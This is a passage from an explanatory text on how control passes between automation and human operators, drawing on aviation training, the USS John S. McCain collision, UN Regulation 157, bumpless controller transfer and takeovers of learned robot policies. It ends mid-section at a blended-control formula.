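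Robot operators usually get worse feedback than this. If a robot fails in 2% of attempts, an operator has to watch 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a single failure rarely reveals its cause. An operator who takes over does not find out whether the robot would have succeeded without help, so someone who steps in needlessly every time the arm hesitates may believe they have prevented many accidents. Where failures do little harm, as with laundry, a company could train operators by having them predict the outcome and then let the robot finish.

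The feedback can also be false. Many robots automatically check whether they have completed a task, and *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how such a check can record a failed attempt as a success. The researchers worried about policies that learn from these wrong labels, but an operator who relies on the robot's reports would learn from them too. The built-in checks in simulated tests can also be unreliable. *PROVE* compared its evaluator with these checks and found that the two disagreed on 8,677 attempts. People who watched the videos without knowing either result agreed with the built-in checks on only 397 of those attempts.

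## Establishing who has control

An operator who correctly predicts that a robot is about to fail must still take control and know when they have it. Pilots face the same problem in any aircraft with two sets of controls.

### The pilots' exchange

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a fixed exchange for flight training. An instructor who wants the learner to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The learner answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." They also look to check that the other person is holding the controls. Pilots call this a positive exchange of control, because both people confirm who has control. The FAA advises instructors to go over the exchange with the learner before the flight.

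Each part of the exchange guards against a different error. The learner may be looking at a map and miss the instructor's first sentence. The instructor waits for an answer before letting go, because otherwise nobody might be flying. The instructor may miss the answer because of engine noise and keep flying while the learner also moves the controls. The FAA warns, in a remark quoted by Aviation Safety, that pilots can end up fighting each other's inputs. The third sentence tells the learner that the instructor heard the answer. The instructor also looks at the learner, who may have given the right answer out of habit with their hands in their lap.

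To return the controls, the learner starts the same exchange and stays on the controls until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." Both may briefly hold the controls, which is usually safer than neither holding them.

In *You have the flight controls*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, an examiner describes what can happen when one pilot gives up control without waiting for the other to take it. A candidate took her feet off the brakes and said "Your controls!" while the engine was still pulling the aircraft forward. The examiner had not expected this and found the brakes just before the aircraft reached a row of parked planes.

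### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Control had passed between two consoles operated by people rather than from automation to a person, but someone taking control of a robot could make the same mistakes.

One sailor was controlling both steering and speed from a station called the helm. Sailors could also steer from the lee helm, beside it, or from a station at the stern. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved from one to the other. But the ship was in backup manual mode, in which any station could take the steering without the others' agreement. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that this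 would let sailors elsewhere take control if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain preferred the backup mode because he distrusted the automated functions. The system had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering. He did not realise that the backup mode also removed the safeguard of requiring both stations to agree to a transfer.

At 05:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered the lee helmsman to take over speed. During the change, steering control also moved to the lee helm. The NTSB concluded that somebody at the lee helm had probably taken it by accident. Investigators never established who, and all three sailors involved denied touching anything that could have transferred it.

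The transfer also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it 1 to 4 degrees right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to drift left. He turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. But the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* found that the steering had never failed.

The helmsman's mistake is understandable, because a wheel without control of the steering feels the same as a broken one, and this system had been reporting steering faults for weeks. Both stations' screens showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text. The lee helmsman had no particular reason to read it because he thought he had taken over only speed control.

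The order to change stations caused a second problem. The ship had two propellers, and at the helm their throttles were "ganged", so that moving one also moved the other. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the Singaporean report on the accident, explains that transferring the throttles to another station separated them, and the sailor there had to rejoin them. The sailors also had to transfer them one at a time. A supervisor transferred the left throttle, then broke off to announce the loss of steering over the intercom, and the right one followed later. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that joined them, but the ship's logs show that they stayed separate. When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at its 20-knot setting for another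 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left.

| Time | Event | Station with the steering |
|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | Captain orders the lee helm to take over the speed | Helm |
| 05:20:39 | Helmsman reports a loss of steering | Lee helm |
| About 05:22 | Lee helmsman slows only the left propeller | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | Sailors at the stern take the steering | Stern |
| Seconds later | A sailor on the bridge takes it back by mistake | Helm |
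| 05:23:27 | Sailors at the stern take it again | Stern |
| 05:23:58 | Collision | Stern |

For more than two minutes nobody was steering, because the only sailor who could steer did not know he had control. The captain saw that the rudder was centred and could not understand why the ship was turning. The propellers were running unevenly, which would have explained the turn. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* relays the NTSB's observation that on a similar destroyer the propeller displays were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge. But the officers had already attributed the turn to a steering failure and concentrated on that.

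A red button at the helm could have ended the confusion, because it moved the steering to whichever station it was pressed at. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that pressing it at the start would probably have prevented the collision. The helmsman and many others in the crew thought the button would send the steering to the stern, so a sailor on the bridge pressed it to help the sailors at the stern and took the steering away from them. An officer told the helmsman to skip the step of the emergency procedure that called for pressing the button, because she thought the system was already in backup manual mode. The button's full name, "emergency override to manual", describes a mode and doesn't indicate that pressing it also moves control to a different station.

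In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to inadequate training and procedures. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and sailors could qualify to work at those stations without showing that they could make the transfer. The NTSB advised the Navy to use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies.

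A spoken exchange might not have been enough to establish who had control. The two sailors could have correctly agreed that the lee helm now had the throttles without noticing that control of the steering had moved. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes the confusion as being about "who had control of what". To catch it, the sailors would have had to establish who had each control separately and compare their answers with the system's display.

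### A handshake for a robot

Engineers can build a similar exchange into a robot. The table shows one possible design for when the operator wants to take over the arm that has stopped with a cup above the shelf.

| Step | What happens | Error it can catch | If the message does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Operator asks for control of the arm | Operator has selected the wrong robot or the wrong part | Software keeps control, and the operator's screen still shows "autonomous" |
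| Status | Robot reports its current motion and its task, "put cup on shelf" | Operator thinks the cup is going to the sink | Operator cannot accept yet and has to ask again |
| Acceptance | Operator grips the joystick and accepts the arm | Operator has walked away or is not ready | Software keeps control, and the request expires after five seconds |
| Transfer | Software stops moving the arm and passes on the operator's commands | Both send commands at once | No message is needed, because this happens inside the robot |
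| Confirmation | Robot reports that the operator has the arm and the software has the gripper | Operator thinks they have the gripper too | Robot holds the arm still and repeats the report |

Confirmation that the operator has control should come from the part of the system that controls which commands reach the motors. If the operator's screen changes to "manual" when they press the button, it shows only that they asked for control. A valve indicator at Three Mile Island had this fault, because it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

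This matters if the request gets lost. The operator sees "manual" and, thinking they have control, starts to steer the cup away from the shelf while the software continues to lower it. If the robot accepts commands from both, the arm may jerk back and forth. If it ignores the operator, they may conclude, like the helmsman, that the controls are broken.

Now suppose the request and acceptance arrive but the confirmation gets lost. The software has stopped moving the arm and is waiting for the operator's commands. The operator, whose screen still shows "autonomous", is waiting for the robot, so nobody is controlling the arm. This does little harm if the arm holds still above a shelf, but it would be dangerous in a car on a motorway.

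Adding more confirmations cannot fully settle who has control. Whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, and if the other side has to acknowledge it, the acknowledgement becomes the last message. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the machine does when a message is missing. A robot arm can usually hold still, but a car should keep driving until it has evidence that someone else is driving, just as a learner stays on the controls until the instructor claims them.

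Messages can also arrive late. An operator might accept control, hear nothing, give up and turn to another robot. If the acceptance reached the first robot ten seconds later, that robot would hand control to somebody who was no longer looking at it. Giving each request a number and an expiry time prevents this.

Transferring one control at a time makes it clear which have been transferred, but dividing control too finely can be dangerous. On the McCain, an interruption while the throttles were being transferred left each station controlling one propeller. Controls that one person has to coordinate should be transferred together. The robot's arm and gripper may be such a pair.

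### Existing handshakes and a mathematical model

MAVLink, a message format that many small drones use, includes a basic handshake in which a ground station requests control and the drone accepts or refuses. It may refuse, for example, because another station already has control. Neither the request nor the reply describes what the drone is doing or how the new station's levers are set. Mismatched lever positions on two consoles contributed to the 2006 crash of a US border patrol drone.

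*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models takeovers mathematically. In the model, either a person or the automation has control at each moment, and each can act to change who has control or stay idle. Control returns to the automation only if both act. The automation cannot give control to a person who stays idle. When the automation has control and only the person acts, the takeover succeeds with probability p, because an interface delay or the machine's design may prevent it.

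If only the person acts, trying to take over is worthwhile when

p × (future cost under automation − future cost under the person) ≥ effort of trying

Suppose leaving the automation in control would be 10 units worse than letting the person take over, and trying to take over takes 3 units of effort. If half of all attempts succeed, the person should try, because the expected gain of 5 units exceeds the effort, but if only a fifth succeed, the expected gain is 2 units and they should not. If the automation also offers control, the takeover always succeeds. When making the offer takes 1 unit, the net gain is 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 units, compared with 5 − 3 = 2 for a person who acts alone and succeeds half the time.

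Banik and Hovakimyan's model therefore gives a reason to build a handshake even when people can take over by themselves. But it assumes that the person and the automation always have correct information about who has control, so it can represent a failed takeover but not an operator who wrongly thinks a takeover succeeded. They tested the model on simple mathematical systems, including a vehicle following a lane, so the results do not show how real operators would behave.

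### What UN rules require of cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies how Level 3 cars, which may drive themselves in a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h, return control to the driver. The car first issues a transition demand, a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and continues to drive. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time. After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop immediately.

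A driver can accept control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road. These rules make it hard to end up with nobody driving, because the automation stays in control until the driver physically acts.

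Confusion is harder to prevent when the driver and the car share control. A driver who brakes hard without touching the wheel overrides the car's speed control, but the car continues to steer and issues a transition demand. Under the regulation, this is an override rather than a deactivation, which would switch the whole system off. A driver might not make that distinction, since many people already misjudge which tasks they have taken over in Level 2 cars.

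The regulation requires the car to show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, but not to give the reason for this instruction, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.

The confirmation may be the weakest part. When the system switches off, the car indicates this by removing the symbol for automated driving or the instruction to take over. It must also make a sound, unless the driver is responding to a transition demand that already included one. So after many ordinary takeovers, the only required sign that the driver now has control is that a symbol or instruction has disappeared from the display. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator took minutes to notice that two symbols had disappeared. A driver who is holding the wheel and looking at the road has other clues, but probably isn't looking at the display.

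Another rule does make the result of a takeover more predictable. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically start another function that continuously steers or controls the speed. The drivers in the Gothenburg study who expected to return to Level 2 would be wrong in every car that follows this rule, so they would have to correct that expectation only once.

Recent amendments have mostly dealt with other matters. *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025) records a unanimous vote for amendments on lane changes and the system's status after a restart. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

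According to the ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UN working party endorsed rules in January 2026 that let Level 2 cars start overtaking without the driver's explicit approval. The ETSC, a European road safety group, considers this risky. A request for approval also warns the driver what the car is about to do. Without it, a driver who is still responsible for watching the road may learn of the manoeuvre only when the car starts to move sideways, unless the car announces it in another way.

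### Advising a robotaxi without driving it

Robotaxi companies can avoid many handover problems by never having a person take over the driving. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, from remote driving, in which the person steers, brakes or accelerates. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, describes its service as remote assistance. Its staff respond to requests for help from the software, which remains in control.

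Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a van and prompts a remote worker to say whether the van is parked. The worker looks at the video and answers yes, and the software then plans a path around the van and checks for oncoming traffic. The software keeps driving the car even if the connection fails. The worker can also take several seconds to answer, which would be far too slow for steering.

But people can still be confused about who decides what. The worker may suggest a path through a junction, assuming that the software will check the traffic lights. If the software treats the suggestion as permission to go, nobody checks the lights. The opposite mistake is also possible, where the car stays stopped in the road because the software is waiting for an answer while the worker assumes that the car will leave when the way is clear. The handshake for such a system needs to specify which facts the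 worker is confirming and which the software will still check.

Advice also works only while the software can drive. If a sensor fails or the car cannot find an acceptable path, a person has to move it, so the company again needs a way to transfer control.

### Emergencies, habits and understanding

The robot's handshake delays the transfer of control. Its four messages take 0.4 seconds if each takes a tenth of a second to arrive, and the operator may need another two seconds to read the status and accept. A car travelling at the speed of the Uber car in Tempe would cover about 47 metres in that time. Uber's immediate override was better suited to this situation, because an operator who began the handshake at the NTSB's braking deadline would still have been waiting for control at the moment of impact.

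An emergency takeover therefore should not have to wait for agreement. But the McCain's backup mode was also meant for emergencies, and it made an accidental transfer possible on an ordinary approach to port. A designer can keep the emergency control separate, make it hard to operate by accident and have every station signal the change clearly, but people also have to understand what the control does. Much of the crew misunderstood the red button, even though it was separate and worked as intended.

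Letting people take over through the ordinary controls can avoid some of this trouble. Under Regulation 157, a driver who is holding the wheel can switch the automation off by steering firmly enough. The driver doesn't have to remember a special button, and the movement shows that somebody has hold of the wheel. A remote joystick could work the same way, but the robot would need to distinguish a deliberate push from a knock.

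The exchange can also become a reflex, so that an operator who accepts fifty takeovers a day may press "accept" without reading the robot's status. To prevent this, the robot could ask a short question before handing over the arm, such as whether the cup was going to the shelf or the sink. A wrong answer would reveal the misunderstanding before the cup moved. This takes longer, though, and operators may learn to guess the usual answer.

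The evidence for these three-sentence exchanges comes mostly from accidents. The FAA attributes numerous accidents to misunderstandings about who had control, particularly between learners and instructors, but this does not show how many accidents the exchange prevents. Researchers could test the exchange by having operators take over with and without it, withholding a message in some trials, and counting how often people were wrong about who had control.

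Even a perfect exchange establishes only who has control. The Asiana pilot knew he was flying the aircraft but did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. In another accident, described by AOPA, a private pilot and an instructor both realised their aircraft was too low on the approach. The instructor expected the pilot to add power and said nothing, the pilot did not react, and the aircraft hit a bank of earth short of the runway. Nothing in the account suggests that either was unsure who was flying.

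## Motion and commands the operator inherits

Even when the operator clearly knows they have control, the exchange does not put the machine into a neutral state. An arm may still be moving, and the software may still hold commands it has not yet sent to the motors.

| What carries over | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | A car is travelling at 30 metres per second | It covers 60 metres while the driver works out what to do |
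| Held load | Motors are holding an arm up against gravity | The arm drops if the new controller supplies no force |
| Controller memory | An autopilot has built up a large steering correction | The correction disappears when the pilot switches it off |
| Stored target | A drone holds an altitude to fly to if it loses its radio link | The altitude suits an area that the drone has already left |
| Queued actions | A policy has planned the next second of movement | The arm continues with the plan after the takeover |
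| Lever positions | A lever on another console is set for a different job | Its position takes effect as soon as that console has control |

### Controllers that start from zero

Suppose a robot holds its arm out horizontally. Holding up a uniform arm that weighs 2 kg and is 60 cm long takes a torque, or turning force, of about 6 newton metres (N·m) at the shoulder. The automation supplies exactly that torque, so the arm stays still. When the operator takes over, a different controller starts to drive the motor.

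Assume that both are proportional-integral controllers, a very common type. If e is the error, meaning the target angle minus the actual angle, the controller's output is

u = Kp × e + z

The proportional term, Kp × e, responds to the current error. The integral term, z, accumulates past error. It grows at a rate of Ki × e while the arm is below its target and stays constant when the error is zero. The automation's controller has been holding the arm for a while, so its error is zero and its z is 6 N·m. The manual controller starts with z at zero. Its error is also zero because the arm is at its target, so its output is zero and the arm falls.

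If Kp is 1 N·m per degree, the proportional term does not reach 6 N·m until the arm has sagged 6 degrees, which lowers the hand by about 6 cm. Without friction this takes roughly a tenth of a second, and the arm's momentum then carries it further. The integral term eventually lifts the arm back up, but by then a cup held a few centimetres above a shelf has already hit the shelf.

Engineers call a change of controller that causes no jump in the command a bumpless transfer. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes on process control, defines the term for a switch from manual to automatic control, but the arm needs the same thing in the other direction. One way to achieve it is to tell the inactive controller what command the motor is actually getting, and to add a tracking term to its memory. In the form given by Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con “tracking mode”*,

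rate of change of z = Ki × e + Kt × (actual command − u)

While the controller is inactive, the tracking term pushes z up or down until u matches the actual command. Once the controller is in charge, its output is the actual command, so the term is zero and has no effect. (If the motor cannot deliver what the controller asks for, the term also keeps z from growing without limit.)

With Kt at 10 per second and no error, the manual controller's z reaches 5.96 N·m after half a second of tracking. If the operator takes over after that, the arm barely moves.

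The tracking is less exact when the inactive controller has a different target. According to *PID Control* (2020), a textbook chapter, it is perfect only when the integral part of the error is zero, so engineers usually make Kt larger than Ki. Suppose the manual controller still holds an old target 3 degrees above the arm, and Ki is 1 N·m per degree per second. Its output then settles at 6.3 N·m instead of 6, a small bump. But after the takeover, the controller also smoothly raises the arm by 3 degrees, towards a target that nobody chose. The software should therefore set the target to the arm's current position as well.

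The controller in the course notes omits the tracking term. It reads the command the motor is getting and computes only how much to change it, so it has no separate total that could be wrong. Its proportional term also leaves out the target, so a new target does not cause a jump.

### China Airlines flight 006

Bumpless transfer works well only if the old command was good enough to keep. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines turned the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not use the rudder. Instead, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left, which moved panels on the wings.

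The captain left the autopilot on. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the wheel's position and the aircraft's bank from the flight recorder:

| Seconds before the captain switched the autopilot off | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 105 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 67 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 52 | 22.9° left | Level |
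| 17 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 0 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute the aircraft flew almost level while the autopilot turned the wheel as far as it could. Then the aircraft, which was slowing down, began to roll.

The captain was worried about the falling airspeed and switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within about four seconds the control wheel was back in the centre, which removed the correction to the left. The recorder then shows the wheel turned as far as 59 degrees to the right, and the NTSB concluded that the captain's inputs had probably made things worse. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. Both pilots thought their attitude indicators, which show bank and pitch, had failed, but the NTSB found no evidence of this. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

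According to the NTSB, the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, so he could not feel it turning, and he did not normally check its position. However, the attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator he was watching, showed a growing bank to the right for the last 52 seconds. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

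A bumpless transfer that kept the wheel at 20 degrees left would not have stopped the aircraft rolling right, because even the autopilot's full correction was no longer enough. Boeing's training manual gave a better procedure, in which the pilot removes the hidden load before taking over. The pilot trims the rudder until the wheel is roughly centred, and only then disengages the autopilot while holding the controls firmly.

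A robot could warn its operator in a similar way, with a bar that shows how hard the automation is working and how close it is to its limit, so the operator knows what they are about to take over. With a screen that shows only "autonomous", the operator can't see that a shoulder motor is at 95% of its maximum torque.

### A handle at 30 degrees and a joint at 50

Operators often steer a remote robot arm with a handle or a small copy of the arm, called a leader. Suppose the leader's elbow is at 30 degrees and the robot's is at 50 when the operator takes over.

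With absolute mapping, the robot's joint copies the leader's angle. At the moment of takeover the software therefore commands a jump of 20 degrees, although the operator has not moved. With relative mapping, the robot copies only changes:

robot angle = 50° + (leader angle − 30°)

The robot doesn't move until the operator does. But the leader now stays 20 degrees behind the robot, so the position of the operator's arm gives a false impression of where the robot's arm is. The offset also limits how far the robot can reach. If the leader can turn from 0 to 120 degrees, the robot can turn only from 20 to 140.

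To get the robot to 10 degrees, the operator needs a clutch, a button that disconnects the leader while they reposition it, much like lifting a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. The operator turns the leader to 0, presses the clutch, turns the leader back to 60, releases the clutch and continues. This takes a second or two each time. It also adds a mode, because the same hand movement steers the robot or does nothing, depending on whether the clutch is pressed.

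Alignment removes the offset by moving one device to match the other. *CHILD (Controller for Humanoid Imitation and Live Demonstration)* (2025) describes a system for steering a humanoid robot with a small leader. To begin a session, the operator holds the leader's grippers closed for three seconds, and the robot slowly moves to the leader's pose. At 10 degrees per second, closing a gap of 20 degrees would take another two seconds, for a total of five. This delay is fine at the start of a session but much too long for an operator who wants to catch a mistake. The robot also moves to a pose the operator may not have chosen deliberately, and a cup or a shelf may be in the way.

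Ramping changes gradually from the old command to the new one. It turns the 20-degree jump into a smooth 20-degree movement, which may still be in the wrong direction. It also keeps part of the automation's command active until the ramp ends. If an arm is moving at 10 cm per second and the software fades that speed out evenly over two seconds, the arm travels another 10 cm even if the operator wants it to stop.

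Some systems combine these methods. In *EgoWild2Dex* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a person can correct a two-armed robot while a learned policy is running. The operator first aligns briefly with the robot, then steers by relative mapping that starts from the robot's last command.

It matters that the mapping starts from the command rather than the robot's measured position. A gripper might squeeze a 7 cm wide cup because its target is 6 cm. If the takeover reset that target to the measured 7 cm, the gripper would stop squeezing and the cup could slip, although nobody had told the gripper to open.

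### The drone crash near Nogales

Levers can cause the same kind of jump. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone operated for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and a lever's function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

On the console controlling the aircraft, the "condition lever" opened the fuel valve when forward and closed it when in the middle. On the other console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the operator usually left it in the middle to lock the setting. During the flight the pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the camera console. Its lever was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped. The checklist required pilots to match the levers before switching, but he had not consulted it.

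The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console did not normally show engine data near the top of the screen, since a camera operator has no use for it. Another display listed warnings without ranking them, and the same tone sounded for every kind of fault. He also found it hard to tell whether the camera console had frozen too. It had not. The NTSB believed that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong. Instead, he sent the drone into the routine it follows when it loses contact. It glided down and crashed within 100 yards of a house, without hurting anyone.

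Although this transfer was between two consoles rather than from automation to a person, an operator who takes over a robot from a desk with physical levers faces the same risk. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the lack of a flight instructor in the ground station as part of the probable cause. The design had also caused an earlier engine shutdown, in July 2004, after a switch between positions on a very similar drone that the US Coast Guard was operating, though that crew restarted the engine.

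After the crash, somebody proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers were in different positions. The NTSB had not yet been able to check how well this worked. Blocking the transfer would have prevented the accident, but it also delays a pilot whose console has frozen. A designer could instead make each lever do nothing until the pilot moves it, as in relative mapping, but the lever's position would then no longer show whether the valve was open.

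The investigation also found a problem with the altitude that pilots had to enter for the drone to use if it lost its link. One pilot entered it at the start of a mission and did not raise it when the drone flew to an area that needed a higher one, because he did not understand the consequences. Such a mistake goes unnoticed until the link fails, and by then the pilot may be unable to correct it.

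### Taking over a learned policy while it runs

Researchers who train robots from human corrections need takeovers that work in the middle of a movement. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built motorized leader arms, which the operator moves to control the robot. While the policy is in control, the leaders follow its joint targets, so they are already in the right position when the operator grabs one. A touch sensor in the grip triggers the takeover, and the motors then only support the leader's weight.

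The operator does not have to find a button, but brushing against the grip could trigger a takeover by accident. Control could also return to the policy by mistake if the operator's grip loosens for a moment. To prevent this, the sensor uses different thresholds for touch and release, and the software waits briefly before it returns control. On the researchers' two-armed mobile robot, touching one grip transfers both arms, the torso, the wheeled base and the grippers together. This avoids the divided control that caused trouble on the USS John S. McCain. But an operator who grabs a leader to correct the arm also becomes responsible for driving the base, which may already be moving.

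In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), the leader follows the robot's actual joint positions instead of the policy's targets. The two are nearly the same in free movement but differ when the arm pushes against something. Matching the actual positions shows more accurately where the arm is, but matching the targets makes it easier to keep the same pressure.

Moletta and colleagues avoided alignment by using velocity commands. The operator presses a trigger on a virtual-reality controller, which immediately overrides the diffusion policy, and the robot then moves at the speed of the operator's hand. If the hand is still, the commanded speed is zero wherever the hand is, so the robot doesn't jump to a different position.

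The trigger may create a different problem. While recording the original demonstrations, the operator could release it to reposition a hand, which paused both the recording and the robot. During a takeover, releasing it gives control back to the policy. An operator who is used to the first effect could let go to get a better grip and be surprised when the arm starts moving.

The corrections were useful for training. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations and 20 takeovers scooped an average of 35.4 grams of rice in 45 seconds, compared with 19.8 grams for one trained on 40 demonstrations. Ai and colleagues found that operators spent 72% less time in control per attempt after four rounds of corrections. People can therefore take over running policies well enough to teach them, but neither result measures how often the robot jerked at the takeover or how often the operator misjudged what it was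 doing. A jerk may also do lasting harm, because the researchers train the next policy to imitate the operator's first movements.

### Actions still in the queue

If a policy outputs 50 actions at a time and the robot executes 50 per second, a full queue holds one second of movement, enough for an arm moving at 20 cm per second to travel 20 cm. In *The Missing Touch* (2026), a version of π0.5 trained on data with 30 target positions per second produced 50 at once, or about 1.7 seconds of movement. *FASTER* (2026) notes that robots commonly discard the end of each chunk, so an operator will often inherit less than a full chunk.

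The software can handle the remaining actions in three ways. The table assumes that they contain a full second of movement at 20 cm per second and that the operator wants the arm to stay still.

| Method | Further movement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the queue | 20 cm | The arm continues the mistake that the operator wanted to stop |
| Flush the queue and hold still | Almost none | The sudden stop jolts whatever the arm is carrying |
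| Blend the queue out over 0.2 seconds | 2 cm | The mixture may be worse than either command |

Finishing the queued actions is usually the worst choice. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that queued actions depend on an old observation, so they may no longer suit the scene even when nothing has gone wrong. An operator who takes over has normally seen something that makes the queued actions unsuitable. Finishing could still make sense for a few actions that are dangerous to interrupt, such as the end of passing an object from one hand to the other.

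Ai and colleagues' single-arm robot flushes its queue at the takeover, discarding the pending plan, and holds still while it waits. But emptying the robot's queue may not remove every pending command. In systems like *SmolVLA* (2025), a separate computer may already be working out the next chunk. If that takes 0.19 seconds, as it did in *The Missing Touch*, a chunk that the robot requested just before the takeover arrives after the software has emptied the queue. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a rule by which newer predictions replace older ones for the same moment. This rule is sensible while the policy is in control, but could refill the queue after a takeover. The software therefore has to reject every chunk that the policy computed from images taken before the takeover. Flushing also cannot cancel an "open" command that has already reached the gripper.

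Blending resembles real-time chunking, except that the software would treat the operator's commands as the next chunk. However, the operator usually disagrees with the policy. If the policy is steering left around a vase and the operator steers right, averaging their commands would cause a collision with the vase.

Blending also works badly for a gripper, because halfway between "closed" and "open" is a loose grip that may drop the cup. The arm above the shelf should probably slow its joints down over a tenth or two of a second, ignore the rest of the queue and keep the gripper's last command until the operator changes it.

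### Teaching a policy to stop

A company might also want the policy itself to stop when a task turns out to be dangerous. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained to refuse a particular task. Some of these policies refused to switch on a stove when they controlled the robot from the beginning. But when the original policy started the task and a refusing policy took over partway through, some of those same policies switched on the stove in every attempt. They had apparently learned only to avoid starting the task, so they continued it once it was under way.

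Policies could also be unsafe without finishing the task. Some that took over from a robot holding a bottle dropped the bottle without ever putting it on the forbidden rack.

Liu and colleagues changed the training examples for the forbidden task so that the correct action at every moment was to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They also trained on normal examples of other tasks, because without these the robot lost its ability to do anything else. After a switch partway through, the new policy completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and no objects were recorded as dropped or knocked over.

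They also measured how far a held object moved after the switch:

| Policy that took over | Average movement of the object | Gripper still touching it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 28.7 cm | 13.1% |
| Trained to return the arm to its home position | 27.6 cm | 98.8% |
| Trained to hold still | 3.1 cm | 97.3% |

The original policy was carrying on with the task and putting the object down, so its figures don't show a failed stop. The policy trained to return home is a fairer comparison. It kept hold of the object nearly every time but carried it about 28 cm, possibly into something else. Even 3.1 cm of movement could matter for a cup a few centimetres above a shelf.

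Liu and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, with another policy taking over instead of a person. In every task they used, a scripted command to hold still prevented both completion and accidents. An operator with a stop button could therefore have got a good result with that command, without any new training. The training is more useful when no operator is watching and the policy has to stop by itself. It has not been shown to help when holding still is the wrong response, such as when an object is already tipping over. Liu and colleagues suggest teaching other responses for those cases.

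### When an immediate stop is dangerous

A stop command can work in several ways. If it cuts power to the motors, an arm without brakes falls because it loses the motor torque that was holding it up. If the motors stay on and hold their position, the arm stays up but may stop too abruptly for its load.

Suppose a robot carries a 5 kg box sideways at half a metre per second. If it stops in 0.05 seconds, the box decelerates at 10 m/s² and the gripper must withstand a sideways force of 50 newtons, about the same as the box's weight. If it stops in half a second, the force is only 5 newtons, but the box travels 12.5 cm before stopping instead of 1.25 cm. The safer stopping time depends on whether the greater danger is the box slipping or hitting a person in its path, so no fixed setting suits both cases.

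A walking robot has a harder problem, because during much of each step it is falling forwards and relies on the next foot to catch it. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on top of a light leg, it can come to rest only by putting a foot ahead of its centre of mass by

distance = speed × √(height of the centre of mass ÷ g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². For a robot that walks at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the distance is about 30 cm. If the operator's takeover freezes the legs before that foot is in place, the robot falls over, perhaps with a load in its arms or onto somebody beside it.

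The safer command is to walk at zero speed, which lets the software take the steps needed to stop and stay balanced. CHILD similarly sends the walking controller a speed of zero unless the operator has switched on joystick control for walking. The legs stay under automatic control while the operator moves the arms.

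## When the machine still shares control after a takeover

CHILD's operator and its software control different parts of the robot, but some machines keep changing the operator's own commands after a takeover. An operator who correctly believes they control the arm can then push the joystick forward and see the arm barely move.

### Mixing two commands

In blended control, the machine executes a weighted average of the person's command and the automation's:

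u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_robot

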